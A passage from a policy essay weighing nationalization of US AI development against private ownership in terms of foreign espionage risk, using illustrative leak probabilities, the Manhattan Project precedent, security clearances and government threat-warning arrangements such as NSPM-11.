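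The main objection to nationalization is that it could place the program's secrets inside agencies that foreign services have already penetrated. A state-run program would have overseers, auditors and security officers, any of whom could spy for a foreign service, as Ames and Hanssen did.

The number of people with access matters here, as it did for the Soviet agents. Suppose that 200 employees of a private developer know an important method, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of selling it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one will sell is about 18 percent. If nationalization adds 300 officials with the same individual risk, the chance rises to about 39 percent. If better vetting then halved everyone's risk, the chance would fall to about 22 percent, still higher than before nationalization. The government would have to cut the individual risk by 60 percent to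 offset the extra people.

These numbers are also invented, and a government could avoid much of the problem by giving fewer officials access to the program. It can own a program without sharing the training methods with the CIA or the FBI. But governments find it hard to fund and supervise something very expensive without telling many people about it.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for a state-run AI program. Soviet intelligence penetrated it despite its military security and isolated sites, which shows that state control and a remote location are not enough to keep spies out. Feith's claim that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as it took the Soviets to penetrate the project is too simple, because Soviet scientists also had to build a bomb and could eventually have designed one without stolen plans.

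Nationalization could also make some secrets easier to steal by driving people away. American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so a classified program would have to exclude many experienced researchers or make exceptions for them. Excluding them would remove some people whom a foreign government could pressure through relatives at home. But the excluded researchers would take everything they remembered to other employers, possibly abroad.

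A developer could receive many of the same warnings while remaining private. American defence contractors already do, and NSPM-11 offers AI companies technical support similar to what those contractors get. The September advisory on distillation shows that the agencies can tell private developers what to look for in their own records, at least when the warning is general enough to publish.

A warning about a particular employee is harder to share, because it might come from a single spy in a foreign service. If the company dismissed the employee at once, the foreign service might ask who had known about him and find the spy. The government would want the company to act slowly, perhaps by moving him to less important work under a pretext. The FBI did something similar when it offered Hanssen a new post before arresting him. The government could order such a move in a state-run program, but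 with a private company it would have to trust one or two executives to arrange it and keep quiet.

This is an advantage for state ownership, but probably a small one, because intelligence services also keep such secrets from other parts of their own government, as the GRU may have done with its report on Polyakov. A state-run AI program could be the last to learn of a spy in its own ranks if the agency with the source did not trust the program.

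Relations between a company and the government can also break down. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its systems for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign threats. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits.

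NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them make exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute could therefore keep receiving warnings only if the officials it had angered granted an exception. Congress could remove that uncertainty by requiring the agencies to warn any major AI developer about a serious threat to its secrets, regardless of its contracts. That would give a private developer much of the benefit of state ownership without moving its secrets into the government.
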